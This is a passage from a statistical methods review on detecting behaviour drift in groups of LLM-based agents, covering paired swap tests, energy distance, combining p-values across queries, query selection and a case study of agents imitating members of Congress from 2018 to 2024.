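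A much simpler statistic detects a move shared by all six agents. It is the average of the six differences between an agent's September position and its March position (September minus March). Swapping an agent's timepoints reverses the sign of its difference, so the average can be as far from 0 as the real one only if all six signs agree. This happens in 2 of the 64 possible combinations of swaps, so the p-value is 2/64 whether the agents all moved by +0.5 or by +3.

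The energy distance measures how much the cloud of September points differs from the cloud of March points, and a small step by every agent hardly changes the cloud. The average move directly uses the link between each agent's two points but, like any test of averages, misses a growing spread. The two statistics are closely related, since replacing the distances in δ with squared distances gives essentially a test of the average move.

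The exact zeros are peculiar to points on a line. In two or more dimensions, if two agents take the same small step, their pair contributes roughly

(part of the step at right angles to the line between the agents)² / (distance between the agents)

The contribution is positive, but it shrinks with the square of the step, so halving the step cuts it to a quarter. Noise in the agents' points can then easily hide it, especially when the agents are far apart.

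An operator who suspects a shared cause, such as a new base model, should therefore test the average move, which is the length of the average of the 40 arrows from March to September in the joint space. An operator who worries that the agents are drifting apart needs the energy distance. Running both tests is reasonable if the operator plans it beforehand and uses a cut-off of 0.025 for each.

### What the swaps assume

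The swap test's exact guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that for each agent, the pair (March point, September point) is as likely as the same pair in reverse order. This is a stronger condition than the null hypothesis of equal distributions.

Exchangeability implies equal distributions at the two dates, but not the reverse. Suppose a third of the agents approve 7 refunds in March, a third approve 10 and a third approve 13. In September the first third approve 10, the second approve 13 and the last approve 7. The distribution is the same in both months, but a third of the agents have gone from 7 to 10 and none from 10 to 7, so anyone who saw the paired data could tell which month came first.

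Ditzhaus and Gaigall concluded in 2020 that this ruled out permutation tests for paired data, and resampled whole pairs instead. But Bugni and colleagues later proved that with two dates, swapping within units gives the intended false-positive rate as the number of units grows, even if only the distributions at the two dates are equal. A swap only reverses the sign of a unit's change, so the variances and covariances of the changes stay the same. Bugni and colleagues credit Gaigall, and later work by Ditzhaus and Gaigall, with similar earlier results.

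Their theorem covers a single number per unit and the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up squared differences between two cumulative distributions, so it does not directly cover Bridgeford and Helm's test. The two are closely related, since Sejdinovic and colleagues note that in one dimension the energy distance is twice the Cramér–von Mises distance. The same argument about signs seems likely to work for points in a joint space, but nobody has published a proof.

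In simulations by Bugni and colleagues, their basic swap test had a false-positive rate of 4.2% to 5.3% with two dates and 30 to 480 units. These results don't settle the matter either, because both designs use normally distributed data with equal variances, and such data are exchangeable anyway when there are only two dates.

With three dates, the assumption starts to matter. In one of the paper's designs, the same test, shuffling three labels within each unit, falsely detected a change about 13% of the time, and adding units did not lower that rate. Dividing the statistic by an estimate of its variability (studentising) brought the rate back to about 5%. An operator who adds a June measurement and shuffles all three months together would need this correction.

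Chung and Romano made the general point in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) that a permutation test is exact if the distributions are identical, but can mislead if the analyst only wants to know whether some feature of them, such as the average, is the same. Studentising also fixes this in large samples. The problem matters to an operator who tests the average move, because flipping signs assumes that a move in one direction is as likely as a move of the same size in the other. If most agents drift slightly in one direction and a few jump far in the other, the average move may be zero even though the assumption fails.

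An operator can also easily break exchangeability by accident. If they collect 25 replicates per query in March but only 10 in September, the September averages are noisier, so the September points scatter more widely. With enough agents, the test will detect this difference even though no agent has changed. Both dates need the same queries, number of replicates and embedding model.

Finally, the software tosses a separate coin for each agent to decide whether to swap its two timepoints, which is correct only if the agents change independently. If one event moves all 40 agents in the same direction, the test wrongly treats their changes as 40 separate pieces of evidence.

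### Agents that join or leave

An agent that exists at only one date has no second label to swap. The simplest solution is to test only the agents present in both months, but this can miss a change in the group's average caused by agents joining or leaving. If agents E and F leave the refund group after March and no other agent changes, the group's average falls from 10 to 8.75. A customer who gets a random agent will notice the difference, but a test of the four remaining agents will correctly find no change in them. The operator has to decide beforehand whether a change in membership counts as a change in the group.

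Agents observed at only one of the two dates still provide information if agents come and go for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) tests for a difference in averages by swapping the date labels within complete pairs, shuffling the unpaired observations freely between the two dates, and combining the two results using weights.

Matabuena, Félix and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesis testing for matched pairs with missing data by maximum mean discrepancy*, do something similar for MMD, and therefore for the energy distance. They needed it for a diabetes study that monitored people's glucose levels at the start and again five years later, by which time many had dropped out. Their combined statistic is

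T = α × T₁ + (1 − α) × T₂

where T₁ compares the two dates among complete pairs, T₂ compares them among the leftovers, and the analyst chooses the weight α between 0 and 1. They shuffle the leftovers freely and multiply the terms for complete pairs by random weights, a more general version of random signs.

Agents often drop out for reasons related to their scores. Suppose an operator retires the agents with the highest approval counts in March. Some of them scored high only because of noise in the March replicates. This selection breaks exchangeability, because the remaining agents' March noise was on the low side on average, so their scores will tend to rise in September even if none of them has changed.

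When an agent's chance of leaving depends only on its first measurement, Matabuena and colleagues estimate that chance and give more weight to remaining agents that resemble those that left. If half of the high-scoring agents left, each remaining one counts twice. With only 40 agents, these estimates would be rough. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) offers a test that stays valid no matter why data are missing, but it compares two separate samples, not paired measurements.

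### Power in the published simulations

Bridgeford and Helm measured their test's power on artificial agents whose answers are lists of 200 numbers. Each agent has a stable character that affects only five underlying dimensions. Each query applies a different random rotation to the lists, which spreads the signal over all 200 numbers, and the software then adds fresh noise to each replicate. The agents belong to either a signal class or a null class. In the signal class, the average profile shifts between the two dates from the first of the five dimensions towards the last, while its overall size stays constant. An effect size between 0 and 1 sets how far it shifts. In the null class, nothing changes.

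They compared the group test with three alternatives. The first, which they call the oracle, uses information that no real operator has. It undoes the rotations, keeps only the five relevant dimensions, subtracts each agent's March average from its September average and applies Hotelling's T² test, the version of the t test for several dimensions at once. For n agents with average difference D̄ and covariance matrix S,

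T² = n × D̄ᵀ S⁻¹ D̄

The other two use distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other, to test whether the data depend on the date. One uses the agents' full averaged answers and the other uses their points in the joint space. Both treat the two dates as independent samples and ignore which points belong to the same agent. For two equally large samples, the distance covariance used to compute this measure is one-eighth of the energy distance, so the method that uses the joint space differs from the group test mainly in how it shuffles.

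With 40 agents, 25 queries and 10 replicates, the group test's power rose with the effect size and stayed close to the oracle's. The two unpaired methods detected a change only at the largest effect sizes. Bridgeford and Helm also fixed the effect size at 0.2 and varied the number of agents. The group test's power rose from about 50% with 10 agents to over 95% with 80. The oracle's power approached 100% with fewer agents, and the unpaired methods rarely detected the change. More queries and more replicates also raised the group test's power. Its false-positive rate stayed near 5%.

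Paired methods do outperform unpaired ones, but the design almost guarantees this. With the published settings, an effect size of 0.2 shifts the class average by about 0.2, while the agents' stable characters have a standard deviation of 1 in each relevant dimension. The difference between the averages of two separate samples of 40 such agents has a standard error of 0.22 in each of those dimensions, so an unpaired test has almost no chance of detecting the shift.

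The comparison doesn't show that the energy distance is a good statistic to pair. Bridgeford and Helm did not include a test of the average move in the joint space. Such a test would need no secret information, and it might do better because the simulated agents all take the same step.

The paper also describes its simulations inconsistently. The caption of the results figure gives 200 trials for most panels and 40 for panel D, while the appendix gives 500 throughout. The panel labels also differ, with panel D varying the number of replicates according to the caption and the number of agents according to the appendix. The result for group size may therefore rest on 40, 200 or 500 trials. With 500 trials, a measured false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of 1 percentage point. With 40, the standard error is over 3 points, and a true rate of 10% could easily be measured as 5%.

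The appendix also says that there are N agents "per group" and that agents join one of the two classes at random. If N = 10 were the total across both classes, the signal class would have six or more agents only 38% of the time. An exact test cannot reach 0.05 with five or fewer, so a power of 50% would be impossible. Therefore, 10 must be the size of the group being tested.

A bigger limitation is that Bridgeford and Helm simulated only shifts of the average, not a group whose spread grows or one in which a few agents move far. Such changes can be much harder to detect. Bugni and colleagues simulated a 22% increase in the standard deviation between two dates. With 30 units, their basic swap test detected it in 7% of runs, barely more than the false-positive rate. A version that uses a large-sample formula instead of swaps detected it in 8% of runs with 30 units, 16% with 120 and 65% with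 480.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, found a similar pattern for MMD with two widely used kernels. They took embeddings of music, audio and images, with 780 samples on each side, and either shifted one side or rotated it while keeping its average and total variance the same. Both kernels detected the shift in all 20 runs in every setting, but detected the rotation in at most 4 of 20. With 10,000 samples on each side, one of the two kernels detected the rotation of image embeddings every time.

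Their embeddings had 128 to 2,048 dimensions and their samples were unpaired, so the contrast may be weaker for paired agents in a joint space with only a few dimensions. Still, 40 agents is a small sample, and the published power figures apply only if the agents all shift in the same direction.

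## Choosing and combining queries and repeated answers

An operator with 40 agents usually cannot get more of them, but can choose which queries to ask, how many to ask, and how many times each agent answers each one. These choices and the way the test combines evidence from different queries affect which changes it can detect.

### One distance or many tests

Bridgeford and Helm combine the queries before testing. They compute the distance between two agents by adding up squared differences over all the queries, so they run the swap test only once.

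An operator could instead test each query separately and then combine the M p-values. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms:

X² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_M)

If nothing has changed and the M tests are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2M degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2M. A value well above 2M is evidence of a change.

The operator could also test each of the M queries separately to find which ones changed, and correct for running M tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by M. Holm's version multiplies the smallest p-value by M, the next smallest by M − 1 and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. It detects more changes than Bonferroni with the same protection against false positives.

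Two invented sets of results from 20 queries show how much the choice matters:

| p-values | Fisher's method | Smallest p-value × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 are 0.2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| One is 0.001 and the others are 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

If every query changes slightly, Fisher's method detects the change and the Bonferroni correction misses it. The reverse happens when only one query changes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2018), in *TFisher Tests*, report that for very large numbers of tests, Fisher's method is best if every test carries a signal, and the smallest p-value is best if very few do. By their criterion, "very few" would be about three queries out of 100. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) explains that no rule is best for every pattern of changes, because any rule that treats smaller p-values as stronger evidence is best for some pattern.

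Using too few shuffles can also hide a change. With 1,000 random shuffles, a p-value cannot be lower than about 0.001, so one query can add at most 13.8 to X². If one query out of 100 changes completely and the rest stay the same, X² will be about 212 on average, but it must reach 234 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Bridgeford and Helm therefore overstate Fisher's method when they describe it as sensitive to changes in any subset of queries. The Bonferroni correction would also miss this change, because 0.001 × 100 is 0.1. To detect it, the Bonferroni correction needs at least 1,999 shuffles. If each of the 100 queries is tested with a swap test, it also needs at least 12 agents, because the smallest exact p-value with n agents is 2/2ⁿ.

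A single distance has no such ceiling. It depends on the sum of the squared changes, so one very large change can count as much as many small ones.

### When the queries are not independent

Fisher's method assumes independent tests. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, explain what goes wrong without independence. (Geneticists have this problem because neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together.) The average of X² is still 2M, but its variance is

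4M + 2 × (sum of the covariances between all pairs of terms −2 ln p)

Positive covariances make very large values of X² more common than the chi-squared distribution predicts, which usually causes too many false positives. In the most extreme case, all the queries always give the same p-value. With 20 queries, Fisher's method would then report a change whenever that p-value was below 0.25, so its false-positive rate would be 25% instead of 5%. With 100 queries, the rate would be 31%.

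When the operator tests a single agent that answers every call separately, the noise on one query is unrelated to the noise on another. In a group test, the noise can be related across queries because the same 40 agents answer all of them. Even if the group's distribution stays the same, some agents may become more lenient and others stricter, and an agent that becomes more lenient about late returns probably also becomes more lenient about damaged goods. If slightly more agents happen to become lenient, the answers to many queries will shift together.

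The operator can account for dependence between queries by swapping each agent's March and September answers to all the queries together, then recalculating the combined statistic after every shuffle. This works because the shuffled data keep the dependence. Brown's method, which did best overall in Cinar and Viechtbauer's simulations, needs no shuffling but requires an estimate of the correlations. It rescales the chi-squared distribution to match the larger variance. With 20 queries and twice the usual variance, X² would have to reach 62.8 instead of 55.8. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence, though it may miss real changes.

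For one of the baselines for their agent-level test, Bridgeford and Helm compared one agent's March and September answers to each query using distance correlation, then combined the p-values with Fisher's method. In simulations with 50 agents, 25 replicates and between 5 and 100 queries, the baseline's false-positive rate rose rapidly with the number of queries, while their own test's rate stayed stable. They say that combining the p-values probably caused the increase.

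Dependence between queries can't explain the excess false positives, because the simulation draws independent noise for every query. With independent queries and exact permutation p-values, Fisher's method would not exceed its intended false-positive rate. The individual p-values may have been slightly too small, since Fisher's method accumulates small errors. If every −2 ln p term were 10% too large, so that the average was 2.2 instead of 2, the false-positive rate would be about 8% with 5 queries and 26% with 100. The result is a good reason to check a combined test on data with no change, but it isn't evidence that combining p-values is always unreliable.

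### How many queries and replicates

For the group test, Bridgeford and Helm simulated 40 agents with an effect size of 0.2. With 10 replicates, they increased the number of queries from 2 to 32, and detection was nearly perfect by 16 to 32 queries. With 25 queries, they increased the number of replicates from 1 to 32, and detection was nearly perfect by 8 to 16 replicates.

In both experiments the test needed a similar number of answers from each agent at each date, 160 to 320 in the first and 200 to 400 in the second. This is expected because every simulated query carries the same signal, rotated differently, so adding queries and adding replicates both reduce noise by averaging. Real queries differ in how much they reveal, so these results are a poor guide to how an operator should divide a fixed number of answers between queries and replicates.

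The total number of calls is

2 × N × M × R

for N agents, M queries and R replicates at two dates. The running example needs 2 × 40 × 100 × 25 = 200,000 calls. This can be cheap: Bridgeford and Helm collected 247,500 short answers from a small language model in about three hours on a single H100 graphics processor. If each call costs five cents because the agents search the web and use a commercial model, 200,000 calls cost $10,000.

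To see what the money buys, take the simplest quantity, the average change over all agents and queries in one direction. Its estimate has a variance of

A/N + Q/M + I/(N × M) + 2V/(N × M × R)

A measures how much the change differs between agents, and Q measures how much it differs between queries. I covers changes specific to one agent on one query, and V is the variance between replicates. Adding replicates shrinks only the last term, adding queries shrinks every term except A/N, and adding agents shrinks every term except Q/M.

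The table uses the invented values A = 4, Q = 4, I = 16 and V = 25. The column for the chosen queries leaves out Q/M because that term applies only to the fixed list.

| Agents × queries × replicates | Calls | Standard error, chosen queries only | Standard error, all similar queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 100 × 25 | 200,000 | 0.323 | 0.380 |
| 80 × 100 × 25 | 400,000 | 0.229 | 0.304 |
| 40 × 200 × 25 | 400,000 | 0.320 | 0.350 |
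| 40 × 100 × 50 | 400,000 | 0.323 | 0.380 |
| 40 × 100 × 5 | 40,000 | 0.326 | 0.383 |
| 40 × 500 × 5 | 200,000 | 0.318 | 0.331 |

Doubling the replicates barely improves precision here, and cutting them from 25 to 5 saves 160,000 calls with almost no loss of precision. Using the saved calls for more queries helps with claims about similar queries. Adding agents helps most, if the operator can find more. But if all agents change by the same amount on all queries, A, Q and I are zero, and doubling the number of agents, queries or replicates has the same effect. The published simulations are close to that situation.

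Studies of ordinary benchmarks mostly favour adding questions over repeating them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in the estimated score to differences between questions. It recommends using every available question before varying the wording of the prompts. *GYROval* (2026) cites a model in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. The best number of repeats may differ between queries, though. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided 1,100 outputs between new coding tasks and repeated runs of selected tasks. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median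 reduction of 30.6%.

These studies estimate scores, while the group test uses distances, which depend on squared differences and so also on squared noise. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a statistic with a similar problem. Part of its noise depends only on the total number of calls, but another part falls with the square of the number of repeats, so one answer per query may not be enough. Acharyya and colleagues leave open how best to balance queries and repeats for the joint space.

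A sensible approach is to run a pilot with perhaps 10 replicates, estimate the four variances, and collect more replicates only if V accounts for much of the error. The agent-level test needs more replicates because it shuffles one agent's replicates between dates. In one of Bridgeford and Helm's simulations, the test's power rose from 83% with 10 replicates to 97% with 50.

### Changes that affect only a few queries

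An agent may change its behaviour on only one narrow topic. Bridgeford and Helm simulated this for the agent-level test, with 25 agents, 20 queries and 25 replicates. In one series, every affected query shifted by the same amount, so the total signal grew with the number of affected queries. In the other, they made the shift larger when fewer queries were affected, which kept the total signal constant.

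| Share of queries affected | Power with a fixed shift per query | Power with a constant total signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.083 | 0.924 |
| 10% | 0.116 | 0.918 |
| 25% | 0.192 | 0.871 |
| 50% | 0.584 | 0.915 |
| 100% | 0.928 | 0.923 |

The test wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of unchanged agents, so a power of 0.083 is barely above the false-positive rate. A more cautious version, which uses half of the replicates to fix the axes and the other half to run the test, had a power of 0.057 in the same setting. With a constant total signal, its power was between 0.70 and 0.80.

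The appendix's description of this experiment can't be quite right. According to it, each query in the first row has a 5% chance of being affected. With 20 queries, 36% of runs would then contain no affected query, so a power of 0.924 would be impossible. Elsewhere the paper describes this setting as one affected query out of 20, which fits the results.

Bridgeford and Helm conclude that the test depends on the total signal rather than the number of affected queries, so a small, well-chosen query set can work as well as a large one. This follows from the distance formula, in which the agent's true point moves by s × √k if k queries each shift by s, before the analyst drops any dimensions. To move the point equally far, a shift in only one of 20 queries must therefore be √20 ≈ 4.47 times as large as the shift per query when all 20 change, which is the factor they used in the simulation.

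The results are discouraging for rare but serious behaviours, because real answers can't always move far enough. Many embedding models scale every embedding to length 1, so no two embeddings are more than 2 apart. A shift of 0.3 on each of 100 queries moves an agent by 3. A change on a single query can't move it that far, even if the agent goes from refusing a dangerous request to carrying it out. A slight change of tone on every query could therefore be easier to detect than a serious failure on one.

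Nobody has published the equivalent experiment for the group test. The test would probably do worse if only a few agents changed on a few queries, since most agents' points would hardly move.

An operator who can name the serious behaviours in advance should test them separately. If five of the 100 queries concern private data, testing only those five removes the noise of the other 95. A per-query test with Holm's correction is another option, especially when the operator doesn't know which of the five might change.

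Some failures are also rare among the answers to a single query. Suppose in September each agent reveals another customer's address in 1% of its answers to one query, and no agent did so in March. The average embedding moves only 1% of the way towards a typical leak, and noise would hide that. But someone who reads the answers and counts the leaks would expect to find at least one from about nine of the 40 agents. If leaks are found from exactly nine agents, a swap test on the counts gives a p-value of 2/2⁹, or 0.004.

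Extra repeated answers are worth collecting to detect rare leaks. An agent that leaks in 1% of its answers has a 22% chance of leaking at least once in 25 answers and a 63% chance in 100.

### Selecting informative queries

If many queries reveal nothing, the obvious remedy is to choose better ones. In their paper on classifying models, Helm and colleagues introduce the discriminative factorization, which describes how much each query reveals about the differences between models f and f′:

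squared difference on query q = α₁(q) × φ₁(f, f′) + … + α_r(q) × φ_r(f, f′)

Each φ measures how much the two models differ in one respect, such as whether their training data included politics. The matching α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query brings out that difference. A query is called "orthogonal" if its α values are all zero, because it reveals nothing relevant.

Let ρ be the share of queries that are blind to a particular difference. The chance that m randomly drawn queries are all blind to it is ρᵐ, which falls exponentially as m grows. To keep the probability of a classifier doing no better than chance below δ, it is enough to have sufficiently many labelled models and

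m = ln(δ/2r) / ln ρ

queries, rounded up. For one relevant difference and δ = 0.05, this gives 36 queries if nine in ten are blind, and 368 if 99 in 100 are. The formula applies to classification, but the simple part carries over: if only 1% of possible queries reveal a change, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

To estimate the α values, the researchers make a table with a row for every query and a column for every pair of models. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table, gives each query a weight. They tried this on models with different fine-tuning data, different system prompts and different document access. In all three cases, queries with high estimated weights gave lower classification errors than random queries, and queries with low weights gave higher errors. With document access, 10 high-weight queries were enough to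 bring the error close to zero. The agreement between the estimated and intended groups of queries was better than chance but weak, at 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a simulation, adding queries could not make up for having too few models.

A set chosen this way could be a bad one for detecting change. Suppose that in March all 40 agents give the same correct answer to a question about the return window. The question doesn't separate the agents, so it gets a weight near zero. If a new base model makes all of them answer wrongly in September, the operator has thrown away the most useful query. To select queries for change detection, an operator should compare agents before and after known changes, such as a deliberate model update. (Border inputs, chosen because small changes to a model easily alter the answer, are another approach.)

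### Using stored answers

Stored answers from other models can also reduce the number of new queries. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, predict a model's benchmark score from its answers to a few questions. They place the model on a map with previously tested models, whose scores they know, and use linear regression to estimate its score from its position.

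With four questions from a 1,000-question medical exam, this method had an average error of 0.097, compared with 0.177 for the plain score on those four questions. With 64 questions, the errors were 0.039 and 0.043. In mathematics, the plain score was better at 64 questions, with an error of 0.039 compared with 0.070 for this method. Below about 10 queries, results depended heavily on which queries were drawn.

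Their remedy is to draw many random query sets, measure how well each predicts the known scores of the stored models, and keep the best one. With eight mathematics questions, the chosen set had a lower error than the average random set on model families not used in the selection. The advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. For a new model, they suggest using the selected queries with about 10% of the full query budget.

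This saving applies to predicting scores. An agent that fails in a new way may resemble none of the stored models, so the prediction could miss the change that the operator is looking for. It is more useful to keep the full text of the March answers, because the operator can then embed them again with a newer model or analyse a different subset of queries. The March version of an agent may no longer exist in September to answer new queries, so it is wise to ask more queries in March than the first analysis needs.

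When the two query lists differ, one option is to compare answers to similar questions as well as identical ones. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, giving more weight to pairs of questions that are more alike. With one query per model and task, their method's average error on one collection of benchmarks was 0.070, compared with 0.116 for the method that needs shared queries.

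They did not use this to detect change. If it were used for this purpose and all 40 agents got the same new questions in September, their points might all move together even though no agent had changed. Drawing a separate random set from the same pool for each agent at each date would avoid this, because the two dates would remain exchangeable, but it would add noise.

### Beyond the chosen queries

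A positive result on 100 queries does not show how many other customer questions the change affects. A negative result is even less informative, because the agents may have changed on topics that no query covered.

A random sample of the questions customers ask is the best basis for a broader claim. If a change affects 3% of those questions, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected question, though the test may still fail to detect the change. This calculation doesn't apply to a list written by a language model. Bridgeford and Helm had ChatGPT write 100 questions per topic, 25 on each of four subtopics, and told it that some of the public health questions might overlap. Overlap reduces the information in a list. If the changes on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, then 100 questions estimate the average change only as precisely as about nine uncorrelated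 ones.

Bridgeford and Helm call the dependence on the query set "poorly understood" and say there is no principled way to tell when a set is broad enough. An operator can at least report results by subject and include topic-matched control queries to help distinguish a specific change from general drift.

Testing results by subject can mislead if the operator reports only the strongest result. Suppose the operator divides the 100 queries into 20 subjects, tests each, and reports only the one with the smallest p-value. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value is below 0.05. Running the swap test on only the ten queries that differ most between the months is just as misleading.

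Using only the March answers to choose the queries does not fully solve the problem. Keeping the queries on which the agents differed most in March has the same flaw as retiring the agents with the highest March scores, because some of those differences are noise that will not recur in September.

One safe method is to use some replicates to choose the queries and others to test them. Another is to repeat the whole selection after every shuffle, so that the real and shuffled results come from the same selection procedure. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to rules for combining p-values. They try several rules, keep the best result, and compare it with the best results that chance would produce.

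The operator may also select queries using any quantity that stays the same when an agent's two dates are swapped, such as the distance between its March and September answers. The swap test therefore remains valid if the operator chooses the queries on which agents' answers changed most, in any direction, because every shuffle would lead to the same choice.

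## A test on real data: 99 simulated members of Congress, 2018 to 2024

The power figures so far come from artificial agents whose answers are random numbers. To try their tests on text, Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that each imitate one member of the US Congress, and tracked their answers from 2018 to 2024. The COVID-19 pandemic began partway through, so they could check whether the answers changed most around that time.

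### How the agents work

The design comes from *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025), for which Helm, Chen and colleagues collected over 3 million posts and retweets by members of Congress, going back to 2011. From this database, Bridgeford and Helm kept members who served continuously from 2016 to 2025 and had more than 100 tweets by the end of March 2018.

When an agent gets a question, the software searches that member's tweets up to the given date and picks the two most relevant. It puts them into a prompt that names the member and asks for a concise answer in the first person. Ministral-8B, a small language model from Mistral, then writes the answer.

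The agents answered 100 questions about public health (including misinformation and health policy), 100 about general politics (immigration, the economy, LGBTQ rights and climate change) and 100 about candy and chocolate. Bridgeford and Helm collected 25 answers to each question from each agent for the end of March and the end of September each year, for a total of about 10.4 million answers across 14 timepoints. They estimate that this took 126 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

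The model, the prompt and the questions stay the same, so only the retrieved tweets can differ between two dates. If an agent retrieves the same two tweets for a question in March and September, its answers to that question come from the same distribution in both months.

Helm and colleagues tested how well an earlier version of these agents, built on Meta's Llama 3, imitated real politicians by having it complete real tweets from their first 20 characters. For 16 of 100 members, a classifier was no better at separating generated tweets from real ones than at separating two batches of real tweets. They also predicted votes on 13 bills, with a median accuracy of 0.87 using maps made from the generated tweets and 0.62 using maps made from the retrieved tweets alone. The base model evidently adds information that the retrieved tweets lack. Since that contribution is the same in 2018 and 2024,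 the agents may change less than the people they imitate.

### What the two control topics can rule out

In a natural experiment, researchers treat an event they did not arrange as if it were an intervention. The pandemic suits this purpose because opinions in Congress did not cause it, so reverse causation cannot explain a link between the two. But many other things changed in the same years, so Bridgeford and Helm included the questions about politics and candy.

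Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, give two conditions for a control of this kind. The event must not affect the control, and the control must be open to the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest.

Candy meets the first condition well. If members started writing in a different style, or a quirk of the embedding model made later tweets look different, the answers about candy should shift too. A shift in the health answers alone therefore can't come from such general drift. But candy may meet the second condition less well. Members have little reason to tweet about candy, so new tweets probably replace the two most relevant ones less often for candy questions than for health questions. A general rise in political tweeting could then change the health answers without changing the candy answers.

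The political questions cover that gap. They also cover elections and changes in party messaging, which matters because a new president took office in January 2021, during the pandemic. However, they don't fully meet the first condition, because a quarter of them are about the economy, which the pandemic disrupted. If COVID-19 changed the answers to those questions, the contrast between health and politics understates the pandemic's effect.

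A control that shows no change can also be misleading. Bots and colleagues note that the test may have low power, two biases may cancel out, or the control may share only some of the main comparison's sources of bias. They cite a review in which only 4.3% of 184 papers with negative controls explained why the control should share the main comparison's biases. Bridgeford and Helm do better than most because they say which kinds of drift each topic should pick up.

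### When the answers changed

New tweets can replace old ones on any subject, so the agents changed to some extent under all three query sets. Rejecting the null hypothesis for public health is therefore weak evidence by itself that the pandemic had an effect. Stronger evidence has to come from when the agents changed and how the changes differed between topics.

Bridgeford and Helm first ran the agent-level test on every agent for each of the 13 intervals between consecutive timepoints. If no agent had changed, an interval's 99 p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. For public health, the four intervals in the first two years of the pandemic had the greatest excess of small p-values. Bridgeford and Helm saw only slight differences between pandemic and other intervals for politics, and no particular pattern for candy.

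They then ranked the 13 intervals by how far the agents moved on average and compared this ranking with how close each interval's end was to April 2021, the middle of the two-year pandemic window. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of interval pairs in which the interval ending closer to April 2021 had the larger shift, minus the share in which it had the smaller shift.

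| Query set | Kendall's tau | p-value | Pairs in which the closer interval had the larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 | about 3 in 4 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 | about 2 in 3 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 | about 1 in 2 |

The health result fits a pandemic effect, but the p-value of 0.014 probably overstates the evidence. The calculation assumes that without an effect, the 13 shifts could have come in any order. However, shifts in neighbouring intervals tend to be alike, because political attention rises and falls over years. The same problem affects the match between the four most extreme intervals and the pandemic window. The chance of such a match is 1 in 715 if any four of the 13 intervals are equally likely to be the most extreme. If large shifts always come in an unbroken run of four, the chance is 1 in 10, because there are only ten places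 for the run.

April 2021 is also an odd reference point for an event that began in early 2020. An interval ending in October 2019 is treated as equally close to the pandemic as one ending in October 2022, although only the later one could show its effects. A sharper analysis would test for no unusual shifts before 2020, a jump at the onset and a gradual decline afterwards.

The agents could also appear to change less in the later years because there were fewer tweets. Helm and colleagues found a large drop in the number of tweets around spring 2022, when the pandemic window ends. They link the drop to the platform's change of ownership and a general reluctance to use it. Fewer new tweets mean fewer changes in what the agents retrieve, though this should affect the control topics as well.

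The other feature is that the software searches all of a member's earlier tweets, so a tweet about quarantine may remain the best match for a question about quarantine for years. The agent then stops changing, even if the member later takes a different view. Neither control would reveal this problem, because it affects the subjects that the pandemic introduced.

### Is health really different from politics?

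Bridgeford and Helm take the significant health result and the non-significant politics result as a sign that the effect is specific to health. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against this inference. Two nearly identical correlations can have p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, so researchers have to test the difference between the correlations directly.

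*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that very different p-values can come from similar estimates. A p-value of 0.2 corresponds to an estimate 1.28 standard errors from zero, and a p-value of 0.005 to an estimate 2.81 standard errors away. These estimates are 1.53 standard errors apart, but the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times as large, so the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

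The same rough calculation works for the topics. The p-values of 0.014 for health and 0.11 for politics correspond to 2.46 and 1.60 standard errors, a gap of 0.86. Dividing that gap by √2 gives 0.61, or a p-value of about 0.54 for the difference between the two topics. For the difference between health and candy, the p-value is about 0.09.

This calculation treats the topics as independent, but they are not, because the same agents answered all three sets at the same dates. If the results for different topics rise and fall together, the differences are more certain than these figures suggest. The difference between health and candy would reach the 0.05 level if the correlation between the two estimates were above about 0.25. For health and politics, the correlation would have to be above 0.9. So there is reasonable evidence that health differs from candy, but these correlations give little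 evidence that it differs from politics. The comparison with politics matters because politics is the control for the change of president.

With only 13 intervals, the correlations are also imprecise. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated unrelated variables with 15 observations each, and the false positives had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. They used a different correlation coefficient, but here too only a large correlation can be significant in such a small sample, so the size of a significant correlation is not extra evidence.

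### The group test and its agreement with the agent-level test

Bridgeford and Helm also ran the group test on Republicans, Democrats and all 99 agents together, for each pair of consecutive dates. For the health questions, the group statistic was higher during the first two years of the pandemic. During the pandemic it was also larger than the statistics for the other two topics, and this difference disappeared at other times.

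This comparison is more relevant to the argument than the separate correlations, because it compares the topics over the same interval. But the paper presents it as a graph, without a p-value. To calculate one, we could move the pandemic window to each other possible position and count how often the contrast is at least as large as in the real one. However, a window of four intervals has only ten possible positions, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1.

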